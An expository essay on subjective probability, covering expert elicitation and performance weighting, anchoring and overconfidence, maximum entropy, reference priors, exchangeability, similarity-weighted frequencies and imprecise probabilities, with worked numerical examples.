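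The curve contains information that Clara never gave, such as the 585. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, tested how far analysts can trust such details. They took studies in which experts had given five percentiles, hid two of the five, and tried to recover them by fitting curves to the other three. Neither of the two types of curve they tried recovered them well. They did not test the normal or log-normal, but a facilitator would still be wise to show Clara the 585 before treating it as her opinion.

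### One answer from a group

Suppose a second expert, David, has given quartiles of 360, 390 and 420, but the hospitals want one distribution. In SHELF, the experts discuss their private answers and then agree on a single set of judgements. They aim for the judgements a rational impartial observer would make after hearing the discussion.

Discussion lets Clara and David share evidence, but O'Hagan warns that junior experts may defer to senior ones and that a group seeking consensus may become overconfident. He also asks, "Whose probability distribution is this?" If the experts have merely compromised, it is far from clear that the group believes the resulting distribution. An average of their private answers is not any individual's belief either.

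The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the main alternative, which he calls the classical model. The experts answer separately, and an analyst averages their probabilities, giving more weight to experts who have done better on calibration questions. These are test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

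Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate the test with an expert who gives a 90% range for each of ten questions. She should expect about one true value to fall outside its range. Three misses may be bad luck, since an accurate expert would have at least three with probability 0.07. The probability is 0.01 for at least four misses and 0.002 for at least five.

The full score also takes into account which side of the median each true value falls on. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If pᵢ is the expected share for an interval and sᵢ is the actual share over n questions, the analyst calculates

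D = 2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The accuracy score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D. This is roughly the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, although the approximation is not very good for ten questions. Suppose Clara's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values. Then D is about 1.5 and her score is 0.68. David's intervals contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, so his D is about 10.6 and his score is 0.014.

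An expert could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with a background distribution. The background is usually uniform over a range slightly wider than the experts' answers. For each question, the score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where pᵢ is the expert's probability for each interval and rᵢ is the background probability. With a uniform background from 0 to 1, percentiles of 0.03, 0.40 and 0.90 give a score of only about 0.03, while percentiles of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10 give about 2.5.

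The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by their information score. If Clara's average information score is 0.5 and David's is 1.5, their combined scores are 0.34 and 0.021, so Clara gets 94% of the weight. If she gives a 27% chance of more than 400 admissions and he gives 41%, the weighted answer is 28%, compared with 34% under equal weights. In practice, information scores differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so David can't make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges. Analysts often give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off.

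Nine experts went through this process in a study of invasive species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes. One of their 13 calibration questions was about the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, which the government had not yet published. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. An equally weighted average of all nine scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted average scored 0.928 and used only two of the experts. The two averages gave similar medians for the damage, but the equally weighted 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

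### Does weighting beat a simple average?

The 0.928 overstates the method's performance, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to choose them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights on some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. With ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways to use eight for the weights and two for the test. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 26 wins would be 0.001.

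*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. Their advantage came from information, meaning that they gave narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, performance weights averaged 0.43 and equal weights 0.54, where a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. There is therefore good reason to use performance weights when a narrower range is needed, but not when only accuracy matters.

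Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng did the same with 40 studies and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question favours equal weights, because it raises the weight of whoever did badly on that question. Suppose that one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. If the weights depend on how probable each expert made the results, the two should get equal weight. But leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of the missing tail is then 0.32 instead of 0.5.

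Differences in accuracy between experts might still be luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a mixture of real experts' answers. If the differences were all luck, the real panel's average accuracy would be expected to exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts really are more accurate than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that there may be no real difference in about a fifth of panels.

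Rongen and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on how analysts measure accuracy. They applied five measures to 6,864 expert estimates. Performance weights did better than equal weights on four of the measures, and the researchers found that the fifth does not capture important biases.

This is good evidence, but Cooke is an author of all three favourable studies. The evidence also comes from comparing two ways of averaging private answers, so it doesn't show whether either is better than a SHELF discussion. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to settle that question.

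Averaging experts' probabilities instead of their estimates seems to matter more than weighting the experts by performance. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert considers likely, while averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges likely. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

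Across the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions equally, and 1.65 times the error from using performance weights. A few very large errors make the gap in average errors much larger. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) gives average errors of 1,472 times the true value for averaged medians, 3.8 times for equal weights and 2.2 times for performance weights. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that adding experts makes averages of single estimates worse, because it brings in more extreme errors. Larger panels are more accurate when experts give probabilities.

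### How the question changes the answer

In 1973, Matheson and Winkler noted in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* that different ways of eliciting probabilities could produce quite different results. One reason is anchoring, in which a person starts from a number they have just seen and adjusts too little.

O'Hagan tested this on ten of his training courses. He told participants that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given an answer other than "Christian" to the 2011 census question on religion. He then asked for the probability that more than 8 million of them were Muslims, and the probability that more than 2 million were. (The census figure was 2.7 million.) About 90 people got each question first, and nobody could go back. On average, those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both questions. The same pattern appeared on every course,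 apart from one reversal on one question.

The choice of categories also matters, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. On his most recent course, O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. People who saw "fewer than 60" as one category gave it an average probability of 0.077. When he split it into "50 to 59" and "fewer than 50", the two together got 0.104. The group was small, but an older experiment on why a car might not start found a similar effect.

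Overconfidence is probably the best-known problem. In some studies, people gave ranges that they were 95% sure of, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value. People may anchor on their best estimate and make the range around it too narrow. O'Hagan adds that researchers may unconsciously choose questions with surprising answers, so the ranges may have been reasonable. This explanation is less convincing for Cooke's calibration questions, which come from the experts' own work. Of 320 experts in 33 studies, only 87 had accuracy scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Narrow ranges could explain the low scores, but an expert whose estimates are consistently too high or too low will also score badly.

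People may also take "95% sure" to mean "very likely". O'Hagan asked participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow on a Friday afternoon, a journey that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure they would not exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" they would not exceed. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This is a good reason to ask for quartiles, as Clara's facilitator did, because they don't require anyone to judge a 5% chance. The tails then depend on the fitted curve, which is why the feedback step is so important.

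Protocols are designed to limit these effects by training experts and ordering questions carefully. But Hanea and colleagues found that much of the advice has not been well tested. For example, they knew of no experiment designed to compare asking for probabilities with asking for percentiles, and no study of how the number of questions affects the quality of the answers.

### Calibration is not sincerity

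A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts. If Clara gives a 27% chance of more than 400 admissions and there are 450, that alone does not show that her 27% was wrong.

Good calibration also doesn't prove that a forecaster reported what she believed. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in her town and she announces 0.3 every morning. Over the years she will be almost perfectly calibrated, even if on some mornings she felt sure it would rain. Conversely, an expert whose 95% ranges contain only 65% of the true values may have been sincere.

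As with paid reports, nobody can observe the belief behind an expert's answer, so Colson and Cooke accept that analysts can check answers only against reality. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, draw a similar distinction between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 tosses. Under the quadratic rule, she loses 0.25 on every toss, so her total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The rule gives her a reason to be honest, but if the coin landed heads every time, an analyst could learn that one half was a terrible forecast only by comparing it with how often the coin landed heads, not from her score.

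### Does elicitation find an opinion or create one?

In Savage's theory, a person has one probability for each event, regardless of the order in which an interviewer asks about events. The people in the census exercise do not seem to have had such probabilities. If each of them had had a definite probability that there were more than 2 million Muslims, and had reported it, seeing the number 8 million first would have made no difference.

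Clara's interview also suggests that elicitation creates opinions, which fits Shafer's view that people construct their probabilities while analysing a problem. She arrived at an upper quartile of 410 only after the facilitator showed her that her first answers conflicted. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking experts for a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a one-off event as well as a best estimate, then using only the best estimate in the analysis. They think giving bounds makes experts consider how they might be wrong, which improves the estimate, although they admit this needs more testing. If the expert already had the number, more thinking would not improve it.

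But Clara rejected the 9% as soon as she saw it, so she must have had some opinion to compare it with. The shuffled panels also suggest that experts bring opinions to the interview, because the interview can't easily explain why some experts consistently do better than others who answer the same questions. A forecaster who announces a chance of rain every day may well have a number in mind before anyone asks.

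Clara knew about three bad winters before the interview, but she arrived at 27% only during it. This is probably typical, because analysts usually turn to experts when data are scarce and the question is unfamiliar. The official therefore can't defend the 27% by saying Clara believed it all along. A better defence is that she reviewed the evidence, corrected a conflict in her answers and has done well on similar questions.

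O'Hagan notes that a scientist can also do this alone, acting as both facilitator and expert. Someone who wants to know their own probability can write down a plausible range before a best guess, work out what their numbers imply, and look for a case that seems wrong. But nobody will point out the conflicts they miss.

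## Can evidence, symmetry or data supply the probabilities that the axioms leave open?

Clara could correct her first answers because she remembered three bad winters. Someone with less relevant experience might want a rule that turns a description of what they know into a probability, so that anyone with the same knowledge gets the same number.

### Two balls in an urn

The oldest such rule is the principle of insufficient reason. It gives every possibility on a list the same probability unless there is a definite reason to think one more probable than another. Savage explains the argument for it with three dice. If someone knows nothing that distinguishes one face from another, then for any argument that the scores 1, 2, 3 are more probable than 6, 3, 4, there is an equally good argument for the opposite. Each of the 6³ = 216 results should therefore have a probability of 1/216.

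The argument fails for anyone who has experience of dice or of the people who make and handle them, some of whom cheat. It also depends on how the person lists the possibilities. The eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert reportedly gave a probability of 2/3 to getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. He counted three cases: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. Savage thought a careful version of the principle would show that this was a simple mistake, since the first case is as probable as the other two together.

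He found another example more serious. An urn contains two balls, each black or white. If we list the possible contents, there are three cases (two white, two black, one of each), so the probability of one of each is 1/3. If we list the colour of the first ball and then of the second, there are four cases, and the probability of one of each is 1/2.

The two lists also disagree about what a person can learn from drawing a ball:

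| Probability | Three equal cases | Four equal cases |
|---|---|---|
| One ball of each colour | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The second ball drawn is white, before any draw | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The second ball drawn is white, if the first was white | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Someone who uses the four cases learns nothing about the second ball from the first, while someone who uses the three cases learns a good deal, so neither list is a neutral way to express ignorance. Savage took this conflict as a reason to doubt that people can fully describe their knowledge by dividing propositions into those they know to be true and those they know nothing about. He did not try to choose between the lists.

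Savage did see some truth in the principle. People who disagree about almost everything else give nearly equal probabilities to the faces of a well-made die, which is why the interviewer could use a coin to measure opinions about an election. But he thought this agreement came largely from experience, and he could not make it a postulate because he could not define precisely enough when it occurs.

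### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes wanted a rule that could also use partial information. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, proposes choosing the probabilities that agree with what the person knows and otherwise have the greatest entropy, which is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally probable.

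Suppose a person knows only that a die's scores have averaged 4.5 over many throws. A fair die would average 3.5. Many sets of probabilities have a mean of 4.5. For example, she could give 3 and 6 a probability of one half each, but then she would be treating the other four faces as impossible for no reason. The entropy of this choice is only 0.69.

To find the maximum, consider moving a tiny probability from face 3 and the same amount from face 5, and adding both to face 4. The mean does not change. If the entropy is already at its maximum, such a small move cannot raise it in either direction, which requires that

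ln p₃ + ln p₅ = 2 ln p₄, or p₄/p₃ = p₅/p₄.

The same holds for any three neighbouring faces, so each face must be more probable than the one before by a constant factor. A mean of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.45:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0543 | 0.0788 | 0.1142 | 0.1654 | 0.2398 | 0.3475 |

The entropy is now 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. Jaynes describes such probabilities as assuming the least beyond the given information.

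The rule needs information that Jaynes calls testable, meaning that one can check whether any proposed set of probabilities agrees with it. An average score is testable. His example of untestable information is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100.

Maximum entropy also requires a list of possibilities. Without any information about the average, it gives every item on the list the same probability, so the probability for the urn is again 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the list. Quantities that vary continuously cause a similar problem. Suppose a traveller knows only that a train will take between one and two hours to cover 100 kilometres. The probability that it will take less than 90 minutes is 1/2 if she spreads her probability evenly over the possible times, but 2/3 if she spreads it evenly over the possible average speeds, from 50 to 100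 kilometres per hour.

Jaynes acknowledged this ambiguity and added a second principle. A person should identify the changes of description that leave her with an equivalent problem, and choose a prior that keeps the same form under all of them. If the unit of time makes no difference, for example, the probability density for a time t should be proportional to 1/t. The traveller's answer is then ln 1.5/ln 2, or about 0.58, and she gets the same answer if she applies the rule to speeds.

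This removes the conflict between times and speeds, but she still has to judge which quantity the rule applies to. If she applied it to her door-to-door time, which includes a fixed half-hour walk, she would get 0.56. Jaynes claimed only that his two principles together settle the prior in many important problems.

### Reference priors

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys at first believed that a given set of data supports exactly one probability, and that anyone who assigns another "is simply wrong". Kass and Wasserman show in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996) that he later saw priors as conventions that scientists could settle by international agreement, as they do units of measurement. When Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys replied by asking who needed a definition.

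In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a general rule that makes the prior density for an unknown quantity θ proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the average value of −d² ln p(x|θ)/dθ² over the possible data x. This average, called the Fisher information, measures how much the data is expected to reveal about θ. The rule gives consistent answers whether the statistician works with θ, its square or its logarithm.

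Jeffreys did not always follow the rule. For measurements that vary around several unknown means with the same unknown spread, it implied that estimating ten means from 30 observations would leave no more uncertainty about each than estimating one. He found this unacceptable and decided to treat the means separately.

The rule also depends on how the experimenter plans to collect the data. Suppose an experimenter finds six red-eyed flies in a sample of 100. Savage, in a lecture printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), points out that it should not matter whether the experimenter planned to stop after 100 flies or after six with red eyes. If λ is the frequency of red eyes, the probability of the data is proportional to λ⁶(1 − λ)⁹⁴ in both cases. But Jeffreys's rule gives a different prior for each plan:

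| Plan | Prior proportional to | Estimate from 6 red-eyed flies in 100 | Estimate from 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after a fixed number of flies | λ^(−1/2) × (1 − λ)^(−1/2) | 0.064 | 0.25 |
| Stop after a fixed number with red eyes | λ^(−1) × (1 − λ)^(−1/2) | 0.060 | 0.18 |

The estimates are the average values of λ after updating by Bayes's rule. The second prior is improper (its total is infinite), so it gives no probabilities until some data arrive.

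Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, accepts this dependence on the plan. He defines a reference prior as the one that leaves the most to learn about a chosen quantity from repeated data of a specified kind. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, later made the definition rigorous in general. The prior depends on the statistical model, the design of the experiment and the quantity of interest, so two scientists with the same data may need different priors if their questions differ. Bernardo thinks the long search for a single prior that represents ignorance is misguided.

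He offers reference priors as standards for scientific communication, not as descriptions of anyone's beliefs, and compares using one to choosing jurors who have no connection with the case. A scientist can also compare the conclusions from the reference prior and from their own prior to see how much their opinion contributed.

*Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012) raises the question of why anybody needs a prior designed to have as little influence as possible. One answer is that Bayes's rule needs some prior to produce a probability from data. But Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of unknown quantities, as the fly estimates suggest. Reference priors are therefore safest when there is enough data to make the choice of prior unimportant.

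### Known chances and observed frequencies

If someone knows that 30 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and that a machine will draw one at random, it seems obvious that her probability of red should be 0.3. This follows the rule that a person's probability for an event should equal its known chance, which the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle. The rule applies only if she has no better information about the draw, such as a glimpse of the ball.

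Savage's postulates do not include this rule, and his theory has no objective chances for her to match. He relied instead on a result of de Finetti's. Suppose a person considers a series of coin tosses exchangeable (Savage's word was "symmetric"), meaning that her probability for a particular sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order. If she extends this judgement to any number of tosses, her probability for a particular sequence of n tosses with y heads must be

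∫ pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ dM(p),

where M is a probability measure over numbers p from 0 to 1. She therefore bets as if the coin had an unknown chance p of landing heads, and M described her opinion about it. If she says she does not know the chance but is sure it is at most one half, she means that her probability of n heads in a row is at most 1/2ⁿ, for every n.

This explains why frequencies matter to somebody who does not believe in objective chances. After y heads in n tosses, she multiplies M by pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ and rescales it, so values of p near the observed frequency gain weight. If her M puts all its weight on a single value of p, she learns nothing from the tosses. The judgement that the order of the tosses is irrelevant is still her own, and someone who suspects that the coin is wearing down need not share it.

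Outside gambling, there are usually several frequencies to choose from. Suppose a treatment cured 173 of 250 past patients, or 69%. A physician is treating an elderly woman with a weak heart, and only three of the ten elderly patients with weak hearts recovered fully. The physician could narrow the group further, by sex, blood pressure and so on, which would make it more relevant to her but leave fewer cases, and eventually one or none. The group chosen is called the reference class, and the choice can change the answer as much as the choice of prior.

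### Weighting cases by similarity

Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, avoid choosing a single class by counting every past case and giving more weight to the similar ones. The probability of outcome ω for the new patient is

P(ω) = (total weight of past cases with outcome ω) / (total weight of all past cases),

where the weight s(xₜ, xⱼ) measures how similar past patient j is to the new patient t. Suppose that the physician assigns these weights:

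| Past patients | Number | Weight of each | Full recovery | Partial recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly, weak heart | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Elderly, sound heart | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Younger, sound heart | 200 | 0.1 | 150 | 30 | 20 |

The total weight is 10 + 20 + 20 = 50. Full recovery has a weight of 3 + 10 + 15 = 28, so its probability is 0.56. Partial recovery has a probability of 0.26 and no recovery 0.18. If she gave every patient the same weight, the probability of full recovery would be the overall rate, 0.69. If she ignored everyone outside the first group, it would be 0.30.

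Billot and colleagues derive their formula from axioms about how a person's probabilities depend on the records. One axiom is that the order of the cases does not matter. If recent cases are more relevant, each case's description can include its date. The other axiom is that combining two sets of records gives probabilities strictly between those from each set, unless the two agree. For example, if the physician would choose surgery after reading either hospital's records alone, she should also choose it after reading both.

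There must be at least three outcomes, and the probabilities from different records must not all lie on one line. The person's probabilities are then a weighted average of those she would hold after each case alone, and the weights are unique up to scale. The formula above follows if, in addition, an outcome that has never occurred gets probability zero, and renaming the outcomes throughout the records changes her probabilities only by the same renaming. Wang (2019), in a comment with the same title, extended the result to records in which several cases lead to the same probabilities.

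The second axiom fails in some ordinary problems. Suppose one set of records contains only heads and another only tails, and a person uses the observed frequency to predict two further tosses. Using either set alone, the person would assign probability zero to getting one head and one tail. The combined records suggest a fair coin, so the probability should be one half, but the axiom requires it to lie between the probabilities from the separate sets, which are both zero.

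Small collections are also a problem, because with only one past case the formula would give that case's outcome probability 1. If Bob's records of past five-year periods contain no nuclear war in Asia, the formula gives such a war probability 0, which doesn't help in deciding whether to bet on one.

For a physician with many records, this approach is more useful than Savage's theorem, because it replaces a question about probability with one about similarity. Billot and colleagues admit that their axioms do not supply the similarity weights, just as Savage's do not supply the prior, and they consider the weights an empirical matter. In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) propose estimating the weights from the data and regarding the resulting probabilities as objective. The physician could then find out from her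 records whether age or heart condition has been the better guide to recovery, though she would still have to decide what to record.

### When the prior hardly matters

Subjectivists often reply that a person with enough data doesn't need exactly the right prior. Suppose two gardeners are wondering how often a new kind of seed germinates. Each has a beta prior, whose density at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The probability that the next seed will germinate is then a/(a + b), and after y successes in n trials it becomes

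(a + y)/(a + b + n).

The hopeful gardener has a = 8 and b = 2, and the doubtful one has a = 2 and b = 8. Six of the first ten seeds germinate, and by the time they have planted 1,000 seeds, 600 have germinated:

| Probability that the next seed germinates | Hopeful | Doubtful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trials | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| After 10 trials | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
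| After 1,000 trials | 0.602 | 0.596 | 0.006 |

After ten trials the gardeners still disagree widely, but after 1,000 they would make nearly all the same decisions. A more stubborn gardener with a = 800 and b = 200 also starts at 0.8, but would still be at 0.7 after 1,000 trials.

Savage proved a general result of this kind for a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. A person who gives the true hypothesis a positive probability can expect to become almost certain of it as observations accumulate. The result requires that, under each hypothesis, the observations are independent of one another and have the same distribution, and that this distribution is different for each hypothesis.

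For example, suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.6 or 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds have increased by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against 0.6 would now favour it by about 3.3 to 1.

Two people who meet these conditions will probably come to agree if they also agree on how probable the observations are under each hypothesis. The gardeners may disagree about this if one suspects the seller picked the best seeds for the trial.

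More data cannot correct a prior that excludes the true rate. Suppose a third gardener is certain that the germination rate is at most one half. After 600 of 1,000 seeds germinate, nearly all her probability will be on rates just below one half. Further trials with the same success rate will make her more confident in this wrong answer.

Even without such extreme priors, Savage did not claim that evidence always produces agreement. For a typical programme of observations fixed in advance, however long, there are two reasonable-looking opinions that will probably still be far apart at the end. Opinions that do converge become similar but don't become identical.

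### Weighing a potato

Often a person needs to know only a few rough facts about their prior. In an example from Savage's lecture, someone holding a potato could put enough postage on it to be fairly sure that the post office would not return it, without paying several times too much. They would also think a weight of 146 grams about as probable as 147. They can make these judgments even though they are vague about the potato's weight and tempted to say that they know nothing about it.

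The person then weighs the potato on a balance whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one gram. The reading is 174.3 grams. Savage supposes that the person's prior density varies by at most a few per cent within five grams of this reading and is nowhere more than 1,000 times its lowest value in that interval. The person's new opinion is then very close to a normal distribution centred on 174.3 grams, with a standard deviation of one gram.

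In 1963, Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman called this stable estimation. The likelihood is the probability of the reading given each possible weight. Its total outside the interval is about six ten-millionths of its total inside, so a prior density up to 1,000 times higher outside than inside can raise the probability of the weights outside to at most about 0.0006. Inside the interval, the prior is almost flat, so multiplying by it hardly changes the shape of the likelihood.

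The person can therefore be about 95% sure that the weight is between 172.3 and 176.3 grams without specifying an exact prior. For someone who can take a precise measurement, this largely answers Savage's complaint that he could not determine his probabilities accurately.

The method fails if the person thinks this may be the same potato they weighed yesterday. If yesterday's reading was close to 174.3, the prior has a peak inside the interval and is no longer nearly flat there. If yesterday's reading was four or five grams away, the prior may be too high near that reading to ignore.

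Jeffreys would often start from an exactly uniform prior and reach the same result for the potato. Savage objected in his lecture that a uniform distribution over all possible weights is not really anybody's initial opinion, and surely not one that everybody ought to hold. Jeffreys presented a valuable approximation as an exact conclusion.

### Events that happen only once

Suppose Bob's probability that a nuclear war will break out in Asia in the next five years is 0.01, and a colleague's is 0.6. They read that two countries have moved troops to their border, and both think this news is three times as probable if war will break out as if it won't. Bob's probability rises to 0.03 and his colleague's to 0.82. The bet on war is better than the $5 only if the probability of war is above 0.05, so Bob should still take the $5 and his colleague should still take the bet.

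A second piece of news, equally strong and independent of the first, would bring Bob's probability to 0.08 and lead both people to the same decision. But they had to judge the factor of three themselves, with few earlier cases to learn from, and the next piece of news may be weaker or come too late. After five years they will know whether there was a war, but that will be only one result, and they will have had to choose before then.

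### Should the same information give the same prior?

Jaynes thought Savage had given up too early. He considered it an elementary requirement of consistency that two people with the same relevant information assign the same prior. In his view, personalistic probability "belongs to the field of psychology and has no place in applied statistics". He thought expert judgement deserved attention when it rested on facts, such as an engineer's calculations of stress and wear in a machine, but that the statistician should use those facts and not the opinion itself.

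Savage replied to earlier versions of this demand that he already accepted every criterion of reasonable opinion that everybody could agree on, and would welcome new ones. A person may think one event more probable than another because of experience they cannot put into words, or perhaps even because of inherited tendencies. Savage saw no reason in principle why added criteria could not leave only one permissible opinion, but he doubted that it was possible. He noted that John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap had both worked hard on such a theory and admitted that they had not completed it.

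Subjectivists object that before any of these rules gives an answer, somebody has to choose the list of cases, the quantity, the experimental design or the measure of similarity. This choice requires the kind of judgement that the rule was supposed to replace. Jaynes regarded such choices as technical problems, and the train journey shows that he could solve some of them. His demand for consistency is also hard to reject. If two people have the same information and one gives rain a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, at least one of them should be able to explain the difference.

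But both people looking at the urn could accept this demand without knowing whether it requires 1/3 or 1/2. Jaynes also confined his method to testable information, and hoped that others would find ways to use information that is not testable. Much of what Bob has read about politics in Asia is more like the untestable news that Jones was pleased than like the average score of a die.

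## What changes if a person may hold a set of probabilities instead of one?

When Bob split his question about war into two easier ones, he could narrow the probability only to between 0.002 and 0.12. If no rule gives him a good reason to pick one number in that range, he might take the whole range as his opinion. Statisticians and philosophers call this an imprecise probability, which replaces the single number with a set of probability measures or with a lower and an upper bound.

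### Bounds from a few comparisons

An interview ends after finitely many questions, so it gives bounds whether or not the person has an exact probability. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, based a theory on such bounds. He too saw P6 as an assumption about the world, not a requirement of rationality. A patient deciding whether to have major surgery isn't irrational for lacking a coin she can toss any number of times, and Suppes doubted that thinking about runs of tosses would help her decide.

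His axioms keep the three conditions for a qualitative probability but replace P6 with a finite collection of standard events, built from n equally probable basic events. A random digit, for example, supplies ten basic events. The walker thought her umbrella's survival more probable than the digit being one of eight given digits, but less probable than it being one of nine, so the lower probability of survival is 0.8 and the upper probability is 0.9. The gap between an event's lower and upper probabilities is at most 1/n, and it is zero if the person thinks the event exactly as probable as some standard event.

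Bounds add up more loosely than probabilities. If A and B cannot both happen, and L and U are the lower and upper probabilities, then

L(A) + L(B) ≤ L(A or B) ≤ L(A) + U(B) ≤ U(A or B) ≤ U(A) + U(B).

Suppose the walker's bounds are 0.3 and 0.4 for a day of rain and 0.1 and 0.2 for a day of snow. With ten digits, the probability of rain or snow could be between 0.4 and 0.5, exactly 0.5, or between 0.5 and 0.6. She has to make a further comparison to find out which.

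Suppes holds that the standard events can give only bounds on a probability, so anyone who asks for the next decimal has misunderstood the measurement. His approach would help the voter who could not choose between a Democratic victory and 576 of the 1,024 sequences of ten tosses. With three tosses there are only eight sequences. She would rather bet on the Democrat than on four of them, and on five of them than on the Democrat, so her bounds are 0.5 and 0.625. But Suppes's axioms keep completeness for events, so if the interviewer insists on ten tosses, they require her to rank the Democrat against every number of sequences, just as Savage's do.

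Suppes suspected that a finer scale might not help anyway. He thought that people construct beliefs in response to questions, rather than storing them in memory in a fixed form, and that slight changes in the situation can change the result. The people in the census exercise who gave higher probabilities after seeing the number 8 million fit this description well.

### Badly measured beliefs and indefinite ones

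An interval such as 0.5 to 0.625 can therefore mean two different things, which the philosopher Isaac Levi wanted to keep apart. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, speaks of imprecision when a person has one exact probability and the interval contains the values that nobody has yet ruled out. He speaks of indeterminacy when the person's opinion does not single out one probability, and the person may use any member of the set to calculate expected utilities. (His "imprecision" is narrower than the usual term "imprecise probability", which covers both.)

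Suppose a forecaster has studied some weather charts and settled on a probability of 0.37 for rain, but has told a friend only that it is between 0.3 and 0.6. The friend has an imprecise measurement of that probability and can improve it by asking more questions. Another forecaster has studied the same charts and concluded that they support nothing narrower than 0.3 to 0.6. Asking her more questions will not reveal a single probability, because she doesn't have one, though more charts might lead her to one.

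Levi complains that Bayesians tend to treat the second forecaster as if she were the first. They assume that someone reluctant to name a number doesn't know her own mind, or is failing to meet a standard she should. He replies that her refusal may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not justify a number. He thinks that even a superhuman with perfect memory and unlimited ability to calculate should sometimes have an indeterminate opinion.

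Someone with an exact but poorly known probability should estimate it and use the same estimate in every decision. Levi holds that someone with an indeterminate opinion need not use the same probability in two decisions that arise separately.

Savage looked for a way to express how sure a person is of an opinion. He rejected assigning probabilities to probabilities because, as Woodbury had shown him, they average out to a single number. He argued that even with an endless hierarchy of them, the successive averages would approach a limit, which would again be an ordinary probability. A set of probabilities avoids this problem because its members have no weights. If the walker can say only that the probability of rain is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.4, she has no weights with which to calculate an average of 0.3.

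In a footnote added to the 1972 edition of his book, Savage calls a set of probabilities "one tempting representation of the unsure". He suggests a convex set in particular, which contains every mixture of its members. If such a set contains 0.2 and 0.4, it also contains every number in between. He cites explorations by Arthur Dempster, I. J. Good and Cedric Smith, but does not develop the idea.

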